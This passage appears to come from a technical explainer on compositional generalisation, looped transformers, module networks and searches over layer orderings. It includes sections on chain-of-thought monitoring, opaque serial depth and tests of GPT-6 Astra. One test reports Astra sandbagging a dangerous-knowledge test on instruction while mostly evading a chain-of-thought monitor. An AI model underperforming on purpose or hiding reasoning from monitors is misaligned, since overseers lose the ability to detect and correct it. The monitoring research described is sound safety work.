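Other work reaches similar conditions. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives the example of an image generator that can draw a peacock eating rice only if it has learned what eating rice looks like from another case, such as a chicken. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) holds that a network is guaranteed to succeed on new combinations only if each component received, during training, all the inputs it will get in the test, or if some other constraint excludes the wrong solutions. The network that Wang, Yue and colleagues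 trained on invented facts fits this condition well, since it failed when the second hop needed a fact that its upper layers had never had to look up.

The training set doesn't have to be large to meet such conditions. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) used 16 of 64 possible robot tasks, chosen so that every pair of instruction elements appeared together. The robot succeeded in 78.2% of the tasks left out of training, almost the same as the 78.6% it achieved after training on all 64. Longer tasks may also require certain groups of three or more elements to appear together. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that generalisation in image recognition also depended on the variety of combinations rather than the amount of data.

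### Telling four causes apart

A wrong answer to a new combination can have at least four causes. Researchers can identify the cause by changing one factor at a time, but not from the score alone.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Train versions with more layers | The longest chain the network can handle grows with its depth |
| An operation is available only at the wrong stage | Use the same weights in the lower and upper layers, without adding layers | The combinations that failed now work |
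| The training data reward a shortcut | Train the same network on data for which the shortcut gives wrong answers | New combinations work at the same length and depth |
| Attention degrades with length | Add irrelevant text without adding steps | Accuracy falls although there is nothing more to compute |

On the rearrangement task of He and colleagues, networks with more layers kept track of longer lists, as we would expect if the shallower networks had too few steps. The results on the multiplication task of Bai and colleagues don't fit that explanation, because networks with 12 layers did no better than networks with 2.

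Running the same layers repeatedly does not isolate the effect of adding steps, because it also makes every operation available again at a later stage. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that repetition improves performance on parity, copying and addition with longer inputs when the number of repetitions matches the problem, but either effect could explain the improvement. Sharing weights between two halves of a network avoids this ambiguity because the number of layers stays the same. Weight sharing of this kind repaired the network of Wang, Yue and colleagues.

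For a model that cannot be retrained, back-patching is the nearest substitute, though it also adds steps. A simpler check is to put the intermediate result into the prompt. If the model can then complete the second step, it has the necessary operation somewhere but originally failed to reach it at the right time or in the right form.

Better training data can fix a failure whether the network learned a shortcut or lacked an operation in the layers where it was required. For example, adding two-hop questions that use the neglected facts in the second hop would probably teach those facts to the upper layers. Sharing weights across layers while keeping the old data can distinguish the two causes. If the failure disappears, the operation was missing from some layers. SCAN's recurrent networks already used the same weights at every word and still failed on "jump", so a shortcut is the better explanation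 there, and Lake and Baroni's meta-learning result supports it.

Longer problems usually contain both more text and more steps, so a falling score doesn't by itself show that attention is the cause. Filler adds text without adding steps. The numbers added after two-hop questions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, so the longer text was not the obstacle there. Multiplication allows a similar comparison, because 40,000 × 30,000 is as long as 43,719 × 38,265 but requires far fewer operations. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* varies the number of zeros and finds that accuracy falls sharply as load increases, where load is the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. This suggests that the number of operations matters, but load also grows with length, so the result doesn't fully separate the two effects.

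One task can have several of these problems at once. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments with the highest digit first, matching letters were enough for networks to solve longer random sums than those in training, which suggests that the networks had trouble finding the right digits. They still failed on sums with long chains of carries, and began to succeed only when the training data contained carry chains of all lengths. This was because random sums rarely have long chains, so a network can do well on them by looking at just a few neighbouring digits.

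## Running the same layers more than once

Running a network's layers again can help when the network has too few steps, or when it needs an operation from a layer that has already run. A looped transformer does this within every forward pass by sending the token vectors through a block of layers, then through the same block again with the same weights.

Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, explains layer reuse with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs them twice, for a total of 44 steps. Step 23 reuses layer 1's weights, step 24 reuses layer 2's, and so on.

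The question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" shows what a second run can do. Suppose again that layer 8 of a 32-layer model stores the fact that Lennon married Ono, while layer 20 stores the fact that "Imagine" is by Lennon. A single run reaches the marriage too early. Two loops give the model a second chance:

| Loop | Layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Nothing useful, because no vector represents Lennon yet |
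| 1 | 20 | The vector at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon |
| 1 | 21 to 32 | Attention copies Lennon to the last token, "is" |
| 2 | 8 | The vector at "is" comes to represent Ono |
| 2 | 9 to 32 | Ono stays in the residual stream and becomes the next word |

For this to work, training has to make layer 1 able to process vectors that have already been through layer 32. Biran and colleagues inserted late vectors into earlier layers without such training, which may be one reason they had to search for a pair of layers that worked. Wang, Yue and colleagues repaired their network by sharing weights between its halves, which in effect made it a looped transformer with four layers that ran twice. This is the clearest evidence that reuse itself helps, because the number of steps stayed at eight.

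Balesni and colleagues calculated that if each fact sits in one random layer, a single run finds two facts in the right order half of the time. Their reasoning extends to loops. A chain of lookups needs one extra loop whenever the next fact lies in a lower layer than the one before it. Counting the possible orders gives the share of chains that a model could complete if nothing else went wrong:

| Hops | One run | Two loops | Three loops |
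|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% | 78% |

Four facts, for example, can be stored in 24 orders. One of these works in a single run, and another 11 work with a second loop. An ordinary model with twice as many layers would do no better in this calculation if it still stored each fact only once. The calculation generously assumes that nothing else goes wrong. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented facts scored far below 50% on two-hop questions.

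Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, but not the amount of computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. The model also has to store separate attention keys and values of earlier tokens for each loop. Because it has about half as many weights as a 44-layer model of the same width, it can probably store fewer facts.

### Universal Transformers, Huginn and Ouro

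Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the looped transformer in 2018 under the name Universal Transformer. Their model repeats a single layer and can learn when to stop updating each token. After each repetition, a small learned function gives every token a halting probability. The model adds up a token's probabilities and stops updating it once the sum passes a threshold or the number of repetitions reaches a maximum. If the threshold is 0.99 and a token's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after the third repetition.

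Dehghani and colleagues tested learned halting on short stories followed by questions. Their model averaged 2.3 repetitions when the answer depended on one sentence of the story, 3.1 for two sentences and 3.8 for three. Within a forward pass, learned halting is the closest counterpart to the `while` loop of the halve-or-triple program, but the maximum number of repetitions still limits it. A network that did one turn of the loop per repetition and had to stop after 100 would fail on the number 27, which needs 111.

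Mixture-of-Recursions, a design from 2025, replaces the halting probability with a small learned router that sets how many times each token goes through the repeated layers. Raschka reports that ordinary transformers outperformed it at the smallest size tested, 135 million weights. In larger models, it matched and often outperformed them when the training budget was small, but there was little difference at the largest budget.

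Jonas Geiping and colleagues took repetition much further with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights published in 2025. Two layers prepare the input, four core layers repeat, and two more produce the output. The number of repetitions varied during training, with an average of 32. With 32 repetitions, the eight distinct layers produce 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 steps. Huginn can also run 64 repetitions, which it rarely did in training. Its scores on grade-school maths problems kept rising over more repetitions than its scores on easier questions.

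Ouro, from ByteDance and academic partners, runs its whole stack of layers four times. The larger version has 2.6 billion weights and 48 layers, so it performs 192 layer steps in sequence. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, who trained it, report that Ouro matches ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on a range of benchmarks. In separate tests on small networks, they found that looping made a network better at combining facts but didn't increase the number it could store. We would expect this result if models struggle with two-hop questions because they can't reach facts at the right time.

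Ouro also has a learned exit, but Raschka points out that the published code runs all four loops before choosing which one to take the answer from. In practice, the number of steps is therefore as fixed as in an ordinary transformer.

Larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a literature summary written by Anthropic's model Fable, mostly covering papers that the essay's author had not read. It lists Loopie, with 20 billion weights and two loops, as the largest looped model with a published design. The developers of Nanbeige also chose two loops, because a third brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. When Jin and colleagues ran their edited Ouro-1.4B for 12 loops instead of 8, it followed much shorter chains of references. Developers can add loops without adding weights,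 but so far this hasn't made running many loops practical in large models.

### How many loops a problem needs

A fixed number of loops doesn't change which problems a transformer can solve at every input length. Ouro's 192 steps are a constant, like GPT-3's 96 layers, so Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit construction places both models within TC0. A looped transformer can get beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grows with the input.

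In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single looped transformer can solve the five-cup task for lists of every length if the number of loops grows only in proportion to log n. The same holds for any other task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass over its input. A looped transformer can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network, provided it gets enough filler tokens for the parallel work. Unless TC0 is much larger than theorists expect, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either the five-cup task or the path problem at every length.

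Both solutions double the span they cover with each loop. In the five-cup task, each loop merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. In the network problem, the first loop finds all connections of up to two links, the second finds those of up to four, and so on. An ordinary transformer with enough layers could do the same for inputs up to some length, but training would have to produce a separate copy of the doubling operation for each step. A looped transformer needs only one copy because every loop uses the same operation.

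Loops also achieve more than the same number of written words. Suppose a model writes log₂ n intermediate tokens before its answer, each from a vocabulary of V tokens. There are then only

V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V)

different texts it could write, which is a fixed power of n. A circuit of constant depth can examine all of them in parallel and pick out the one that the model would have written. A model that writes so few tokens therefore stays within TC0, whereas one that loops log n times probably doesn't.

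A loop can pass on far more information than a written token can. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys less than 16 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, and a loop passes on one such vector for every token of the text.

In 2025, Kevin Xu and Issei Sato compared loops with chain of thought more generally. Like Dziri and colleagues, they describe a calculation as a graph of intermediate results. In their constructions, the number of loops depends on the graph's depth, while the number of written steps depends on its size. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only ten rounds. Loops have no such advantage on the halve-or-triple program, because every turn needs the result of the one before.

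Xu and Sato also found a task for which writing out steps works better than looping. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can make many different attempts at the same problem. It can use these to estimate, for instance, how many solutions a puzzle has, even when an exact count would be impractical. A looped transformer without randomness can't do this because it repeats the same computation on every attempt.

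### Recurrence from token to token

The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested on SCAN loop across tokens, passing a state from each one to the next, whereas a looped transformer repeats its layers at the same tokens before it produces a word. Even a one-layer recurrent network therefore takes more dependent steps when the text is longer. It can track a variable that changes often, because the layer that updates the variable receives its own earlier result.

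The drawback is speed. A recurrent network can't process token 1,000 before it has finished with token 999, and this makes training on long texts slow. State-space models avoid the delay by using a simpler update. In a basic version, the state h changes at each token according to

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t and b_t depend on the token but not on the state. Two updates in a row then give

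h_2 = (a_2 · a_1) · h_0 + (a_2 · b_1 + b_2)

which has the same form as a single update. A computer can therefore merge updates in pairs, as with the cups, and process 1,000 tokens in about 10 rounds. But this shortcut also limits what the model can compute. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that common state-space models of fixed depth are confined to TC0, just like transformers. The state looks like a variable that the model updates step by step, yet the model can't use it for anything that requires many steps of real dependence. Updates that mix the entries of the state in ways that depend on the token can go further.

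A looped transformer can also become recurrent from token to token, depending on how it stores its results. In Nanbeige, loop 1 at a new token reads only what loop 1 produced at earlier tokens. Huginn can instead save memory by having loops share storage. With ten loops and five storage slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads a result that is six loops deep, and the chain gets longer with every token. Huginn's developers note that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. The number of loops per token therefore doesn't determine how many dependent steps a model can take over a whole answer.

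### Counting the steps that nobody can read

AI developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, either themselves or with another model's help. The case for this rests on the fixed order of the layers. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token, so a task with more dependent steps than one forward pass can hold should leave traces in the text. Looping the layers also lets late results reach early layers as vectors, which nobody can read.

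*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative with a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything readable. Written tokens usually count as readable, unlike vectors.

The three Google DeepMind researchers count the operations by rewriting the network as a circuit. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers in pairs has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up). A unit that receives four numbers multiplies them by its weights in one step, adds the products in two more and applies the ReLU in another, for a depth of 4. The whole network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, as long as the circuit isn't vastly larger than the network. Without this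 condition, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could replace it.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand, with T standing for the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound | At maximum text length |
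|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

Longer texts make little difference. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for the largest model.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the depth figures by Sheffield and colleagues, gives a rough formula for standard transformers:

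layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of entries in each token's vector. The logarithms come from sums over those entries and over the tokens of the text. For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives

80 × (4 · 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880

Running the whole stack twice doubles this depth to 13,760. By Redwood's calculations, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, so two loops would keep this model within the usual range. Three loops would take it above that range, to 20,640.

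Some proposed designs add much more serial depth than loops do. In Coconut, for example, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. If the 80-layer model reasoned like this for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would be 6,880,000. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning stays at 6,880, because every word interrupts the hidden chain. Redwood wants companies to publish these figures, which they can calculate from the design before they train a model.

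### What the measure leaves out

A depth of 6,880 means little on its own, because depth figures are comparable only if they were counted by the same rules. The AI researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in a row without writing something readable. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for the same model, which would allow only 12 loops.

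Depth counts can be misleading even when they all follow the same rules. Redwood found an unusually high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but traced it to long chains of operations that do very little computing, and considers this a flaw in the definition. Kimi K3 also has a high depth for its number of layers, because it has layers that carry a state from token to token, and Redwood thinks that figure reflects a real concern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published an automatic calculator whose bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten a circuit.

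The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Redwood counts any text as readable if it comes from a model that first learned to imitate human writing, even if later training has made the model's reasoning hard to follow. This makes the depth easy to calculate, but the measure doesn't test whether the text is honest or complete. Redwood also acknowledges that if models were already deeply recurrent, the measure would hardly change if they switched from sending one another text to sending vectors.

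More importantly, depth limits what a model could do in a forward pass but doesn't show what it does. Qwen3-8B followed chains of about three references on its own and chains of 24 after Jin and colleagues added one small operation, although its depth hardly changed. A low depth is reassuring only if it is too low for anything dangerous. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked experts on circuits about this, and they agreed that a bound on depth isn't much use unless it is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Irving's view and finds it plausible.

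The same essay argues that at equal depth, loops are no harder to monitor than ordinary layers. It suggests that 32 layers run twice may even be slightly easier to monitor than 64 different layers, because sharing weights restricts what the model can compute. Sharing weights does restrict the set of possible functions, but the looped model may well be more capable at chaining stored facts, because it can reach every fact on both passes. Both designs have the same opaque serial depth.

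### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became pressing at the start of September 2026, when reports emerged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops some of its layers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this doesn't reveal how many loops the model uses, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

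Subramani tested how much Astra can work out without writing anything down. The test had 24 prompts, most of them chains of lookups, and compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One group of questions shows the effect of adding hops. All of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain airport is named, and the questions differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves:

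| City | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The gap between 70% and 62% could be due to chance, but the fall to 20% is too large for that. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These are estimates from a small, informal test, and Subramani warns that the hop counts in the charts may be off by one. A model might also skip some steps, just as someone who has often read about Belgrade's airport can guess which inventor a puzzle is about without thinking about the Danube.

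Other tests also show a large improvement in Astra. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of competition maths problems by how long people take to solve them. Without written reasoning, Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI (2026) reports this result in Astra's system card, along with the institute's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

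*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 benchmarks to estimate a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, on which Astra was assumed to score zero. They were added because Astra did so well on the real benchmarks, and without them the estimate was 2.5 hours. The scores are easier to interpret. On a test with chains of up to ten lookups, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, Astra scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 28%. Astra's lead was only eight percentage points on multiple-choice questions from British school exams, where recall probably matters more.

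### Did looping cause the jump?

Subramani suspects that it did. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and it can pass back far more information than a single token holds. In the calculation for facts in random layers, a second loop raises the share of four-hop chains the model can complete from 4% to 50%, which shows how a modest increase in depth could produce a big jump.

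But extra depth might have a similar effect without any loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing. If that is right, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six, which isn't far from the factor of 8.6 between Sol and Astra on maths. But the estimate has several confounders, and OpenAI's factor of two refers to GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

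Some of the gain may come from something other than more dependent steps. In the tests with 37 benchmarks, adding 500 filler tokens to competition maths problems raised Astra's score by 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens only allow more parallel work. This result is hard to interpret without knowing Astra's design, because filler might also add dependent steps if Astra shared storage between loops, as Huginn can.

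OpenAI has a different explanation. In a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was on a downward trend "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Subramani, the company attributes Astra's gain to greater intelligence, not to recurrence or training against the chain of thought. Subramani finds this unsatisfying, since something specific must allow a model to take more hidden steps. That objection is fair, but the mechanism needn't be a loop. Better training could give the upper layers copies of more facts, or teach the model to start a computation it could already carry out, as the edit by Jin and colleagues did for Qwen3-8B.

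In the system card, the closest thing to an official statement on the causes, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that this control rose together with the ability to reason without writing, which is a separate ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitorability has decreased since Sol but doesn't mention the architecture. Redwood considers the cause unclear and the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

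Whatever the cause, Astra still has to write out long reasoning. OpenAI gave it programming tasks together with secret maths problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide its work. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor that saw its chain of thought and actions caught it every time. Its hidden reasoning therefore seems limited to a few hops or a moderately hard maths problem, well short of what it can do in writing. That may still be enough for some kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

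Comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of looping, because the models probably also differ in training data and methods, and perhaps in size. A better test would train one model to work with different numbers of loops, then run it on the same questions at each setting. Only OpenAI can do this with Astra, but Ouro's weights are public. Jin and colleagues found that extra loops alone did not help the unedited 1.4B version of Ouro follow longer chains of references.

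## Choosing the operations for each input

Looped transformers repeat their layers, but usually in the same order for every input. A symbolic program calls whichever operation the task requires next. Researchers first tried to give networks some of this flexibility by having software assemble small modules into a network for each question, and later by rearranging the layers of trained language models.

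### Neural module networks

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, answered questions about images with a kit of small networks called modules. An attend module marks where something is in the image, and a re-attend module shifts the marks. A combine module merges two sets of marks, and a measure module turns marks into an answer such as "yes". For each question, a standard grammar parser works out how the words relate to one another. Fixed rules then convert the result into a layout, which specifies the modules and their connections. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

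measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

Suppose the image is a grid of nine cells, with a red square at the top centre, a green circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom right. Ideal modules would produce these marks:

```
attend[red]   attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
   0 1 0          0 0 0             0 1 0            0 1 0
   0 0 0          0 1 0             0 0 0            0 0 0
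   0 0 1          0 0 0             0 0 0            0 0 0
```

The re-attend module moves the circle's mark up by one cell. The combine module keeps only cells that are both red and above a circle, which leaves the red square. The measure module finds a mark and outputs "yes".

Training adjusts all modules together using only images, questions and answers. The name attend[red] is just a label, and nobody programs the module to find red things. Because it has the same weights in every question about something red, it has to learn a function that is useful in all of them.

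This design removes much of the fixed order. A module can run at any stage, and longer questions get more modules. But the layout depends only on the question and is complete before any module processes the image. The network therefore cannot repeat a step until some condition holds.

The module network correctly answered 90.6% of 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. A model that processed the question with a recurrent network scored 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When Andreas and colleagues left all six-module questions out of training, the module network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

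It did less well on photographs. The modules alone scored 42.7%, and adding a recurrent network raised this to 54.8%, just above an earlier system's 53.7%. The parser caused some of the errors. It usually handled simple questions correctly, but it reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to whether people are likely.

### Trees, chains and unseen pairs

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such networks can handle new combinations of familiar objects. The networks answer questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" about images of five letters or digits. The 36 characters and four relations give 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character, when it is the first object, is paired with only one other character in training, so training covers 144 questions.

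They compared two ways of connecting three modules, a tree and a chain. In the tree, one module receives the image and the word "A", another receives the image and the word "B", and the third combines their outputs using "left of". In the chain, the module for A receives the image and passes its output to the module for B, which passes its own output to the module for the relation.

The tree was almost perfect on new pairs even in the hardest version. The chain scored barely above chance, and still failed when each character had 18 partners in training. The chain had no trouble when training included all the pairs, so it could represent the answers. The results probably differ because the tree's module for B gets no information about A, so it has to learn to find B in general. In the chain, the same module receives the output of the module for A and can learn a rule that works only for pairs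 it has seen.

A chain of modules resembles an ordinary stack of layers, but this result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which can process two words in parallel and combine them later. The network that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on invented facts did this when it compared two entities.

Bahdanau and colleagues chose the tree themselves. They then had a network learn which layout to use by starting with some probability of the tree and adjusting it during training. The table shows the results for one type of module in the hardest version:

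| Tree probability at the start | Tree probability after training | Errors on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% |

The network that started at 50% never settled on a layout. It did well because it averaged the two layouts' answers. The tree's answers were right about 99% of the time. The chain's were right about 60% of the time, but with too little confidence to override the tree's. With another type of module, networks that started at 50% did settle on the tree, but those that started at 10% had an error rate of 47.5%.

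Training probably does little to move a network from the chain to the tree when the chain can also answer the training questions. Bahdanau and colleagues also point out that a 10% chance of the right layout is generous, because harder tasks have far more than two possible layouts. More varied data helped. With 18 partners per character, both types of network settled on the tree when they started with a 50% chance of using it.

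*Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a network that predicts a layout for each question, and trained that network and the modules together using reinforcement learning. But according to Bahdanau and colleagues, this method and a similar one needed several thousand correct layouts to get started. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also found that module networks handled new combinations better than two ordinary networks, but notes that the comparison isn't direct because the module networks received the best layout for each question.

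### Choosing experts within a layer

Mixture-of-experts language models choose some of their weights for each token. A layer in such a model contains several per-token networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them. If the router selects experts i and j for a token with vector x, the layer adds

g_i · E_i(x) + g_j · E_j(x)

to the residual stream, where E_i and E_j are the experts' functions and the router computes the shares g_i and g_j from x.

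If each layer has eight experts and uses two for each token, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and about 5 × 10^34 possible routes through a 24-layer model. All of these routes go through the layers in the same order. In the "Imagine" question, a model that identifies Lennon only at layer 20 can't go back to an expert in layer 8 that would map Lennon to Ono. Routing therefore works like a branch in a program, with a separate set of options at each layer. Sharing one pool of experts among all layers would make every expert available at every layer, but the number of layers would stay the same.

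### Treating layers as functions

In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) treated the layers of a trained language model as a library of functions, leaving the weights unchanged. They call a sequence of layers a program. In a model with layers 0 to 5, for example, the program (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 5) repeats layers 2 and 3 and skips layer 4. A mixture-of-experts layer counts as one function.

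To find good programs, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries variations and spends more time on promising ones. The search starts with the standard order and edits it by skipping or repeating blocks of up to four layers. It then runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if the model produces the known answer. To decide where to continue, the search scores each program by

R/v + c·√(ln V / v) − λ·K/D

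R is the program's total reward, v is the number of times the search has visited it, V is the total number of runs, K is the program's length and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours programs that have worked, the second favours those the search has rarely tried, and the third penalises long ones. The constants c and λ set the balance between these terms.

Li and colleagues tested four models on maths problems at five levels of difficulty, and the models had to answer without written working. For Qwen3-8B, the search found a program that gave the right answer for these shares of the problems:

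| Level | Standard order | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 40.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| Hardest | 8.8% | 20.0% | 23.8% | 45.7% |

Many of these programs use fewer layer runs than the standard order. Across the models, these shorter programs solved 75.5% of the problems that the standard order solved and 36.2% of the problems that it got wrong.

These figures show that good programs exist, but the model did not choose them. The search counts a problem as solved if any program it tries gives the known answer, and someone without the answer couldn't tell which program to trust.

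Luck can also inflate such scores, especially on multiple-choice questions. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) used an earlier version of the search on school science questions. The six models scored between 24.8% and 76.0% in the standard order, and all six scored 95.8% with the search. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time, so a search could do nearly this well with programs that only make the model's answers random. Lucky guesses are much less likely on maths problems with open answers.

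### Predicting a program

To do without the known answer, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict a program from the question, using the successful programs from the search as examples. This predictor has about 2.1 million weights. It divides the model's layers into blocks of at most four and decides whether to skip each block, run it once or run it twice. The table shows the results on the easiest level, with one attempt per problem:

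| Model | Standard order | Predicted program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 61.0% |

Llama's gain on the easiest level was about five of 141 test problems. On the four harder levels, it gained between 0.8 and 2.8 percentage points. With five predicted programs per problem, at least one was right on 74.5% of the easiest problems, compared with 65.2% for five ordinary sampled answers. Using either set of five would again require a way to recognise the right answer.

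The predictor and the search are hard to compare because their baselines differ. In the standard order, Llama scores 37.9% on the easiest level in the search results but 51.1% in the predictor results. The two sets of problems must be different, because 37.9% isn't a possible score on 141 problems: 53 correct answers make 37.6% and 54 make 38.3%. An easier test set should raise every model's baseline, but Qwen2.5-3B's is lower in the predictor results, at 17.7% instead of 25.4%, so the prompts or the scoring may also have differed. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, so comparing the gains over each baseline is safer. For Llama, the search added 46.8 points and the predictor added 3.5.

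The predictor is also much more limited than a symbolic program. It repeats each block before moving on to the next, so layer 8 can never run after layer 20, whereas it does when the whole stack loops.

*Dr.LLM* (2025) puts a small router before each layer, which reads the model's current vectors and decides whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. It is closer to a program in one respect, because its choices can depend on intermediate results. In the 2026 conference version, Heakl and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by up to 3.4 points on science and maths questions, while the model used five fewer layers on average. On other kinds of tasks, accuracy fell by 0.85%.

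### Correct answers in the wrong format

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Li and colleagues on six models. They failed to reproduce the baseline scores but confirmed that combining layer skipping and repetition produces more correct answers than either does alone. They also found that harder problems need more repetition, and that undoing a single edit in a successful program usually made the answer wrong again.

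In the original set-up, the predictor's gain came from correcting the format of the model's answers and had little to do with reasoning. A single program, chosen on separate validation questions and used for every input, corrected the format better. When Westerhoff and colleagues used more data, their own search and a prompt that already ensured the right format, the predictor's first choice was the standard order for every model. Its top five programs together still solved more problems, but they came mainly from a small set that hardly changed from question to question.

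Some of the original results already suggested such a problem. On university-level physics questions, the predictor raised Llama 3.2 3B from 19.0% to 39.0%. MindSkip, an older method that skips parts of layers to save computation, scored 47.7% on the same questions but reduced accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 78.4% to 9.0%. A method that damages arithmetic so badly seems unlikely to improve reasoning about physics. The physics questions are multiple-choice, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that programs and predictors trained on this test adapted to the position of the right answer instead of its content.

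### Learning which order to use

In the halve-or-triple program, a programmer specified when each operation should run, but a network with a flexible order has to learn this, usually from whether the final answer was right. If every layer of a 36-layer model can be skipped, run once or run twice, there are 3^36, or about 1.5 × 10^17, possible programs. A flexible order therefore shifts much of the difficulty from carrying out the steps to learning which steps to take.

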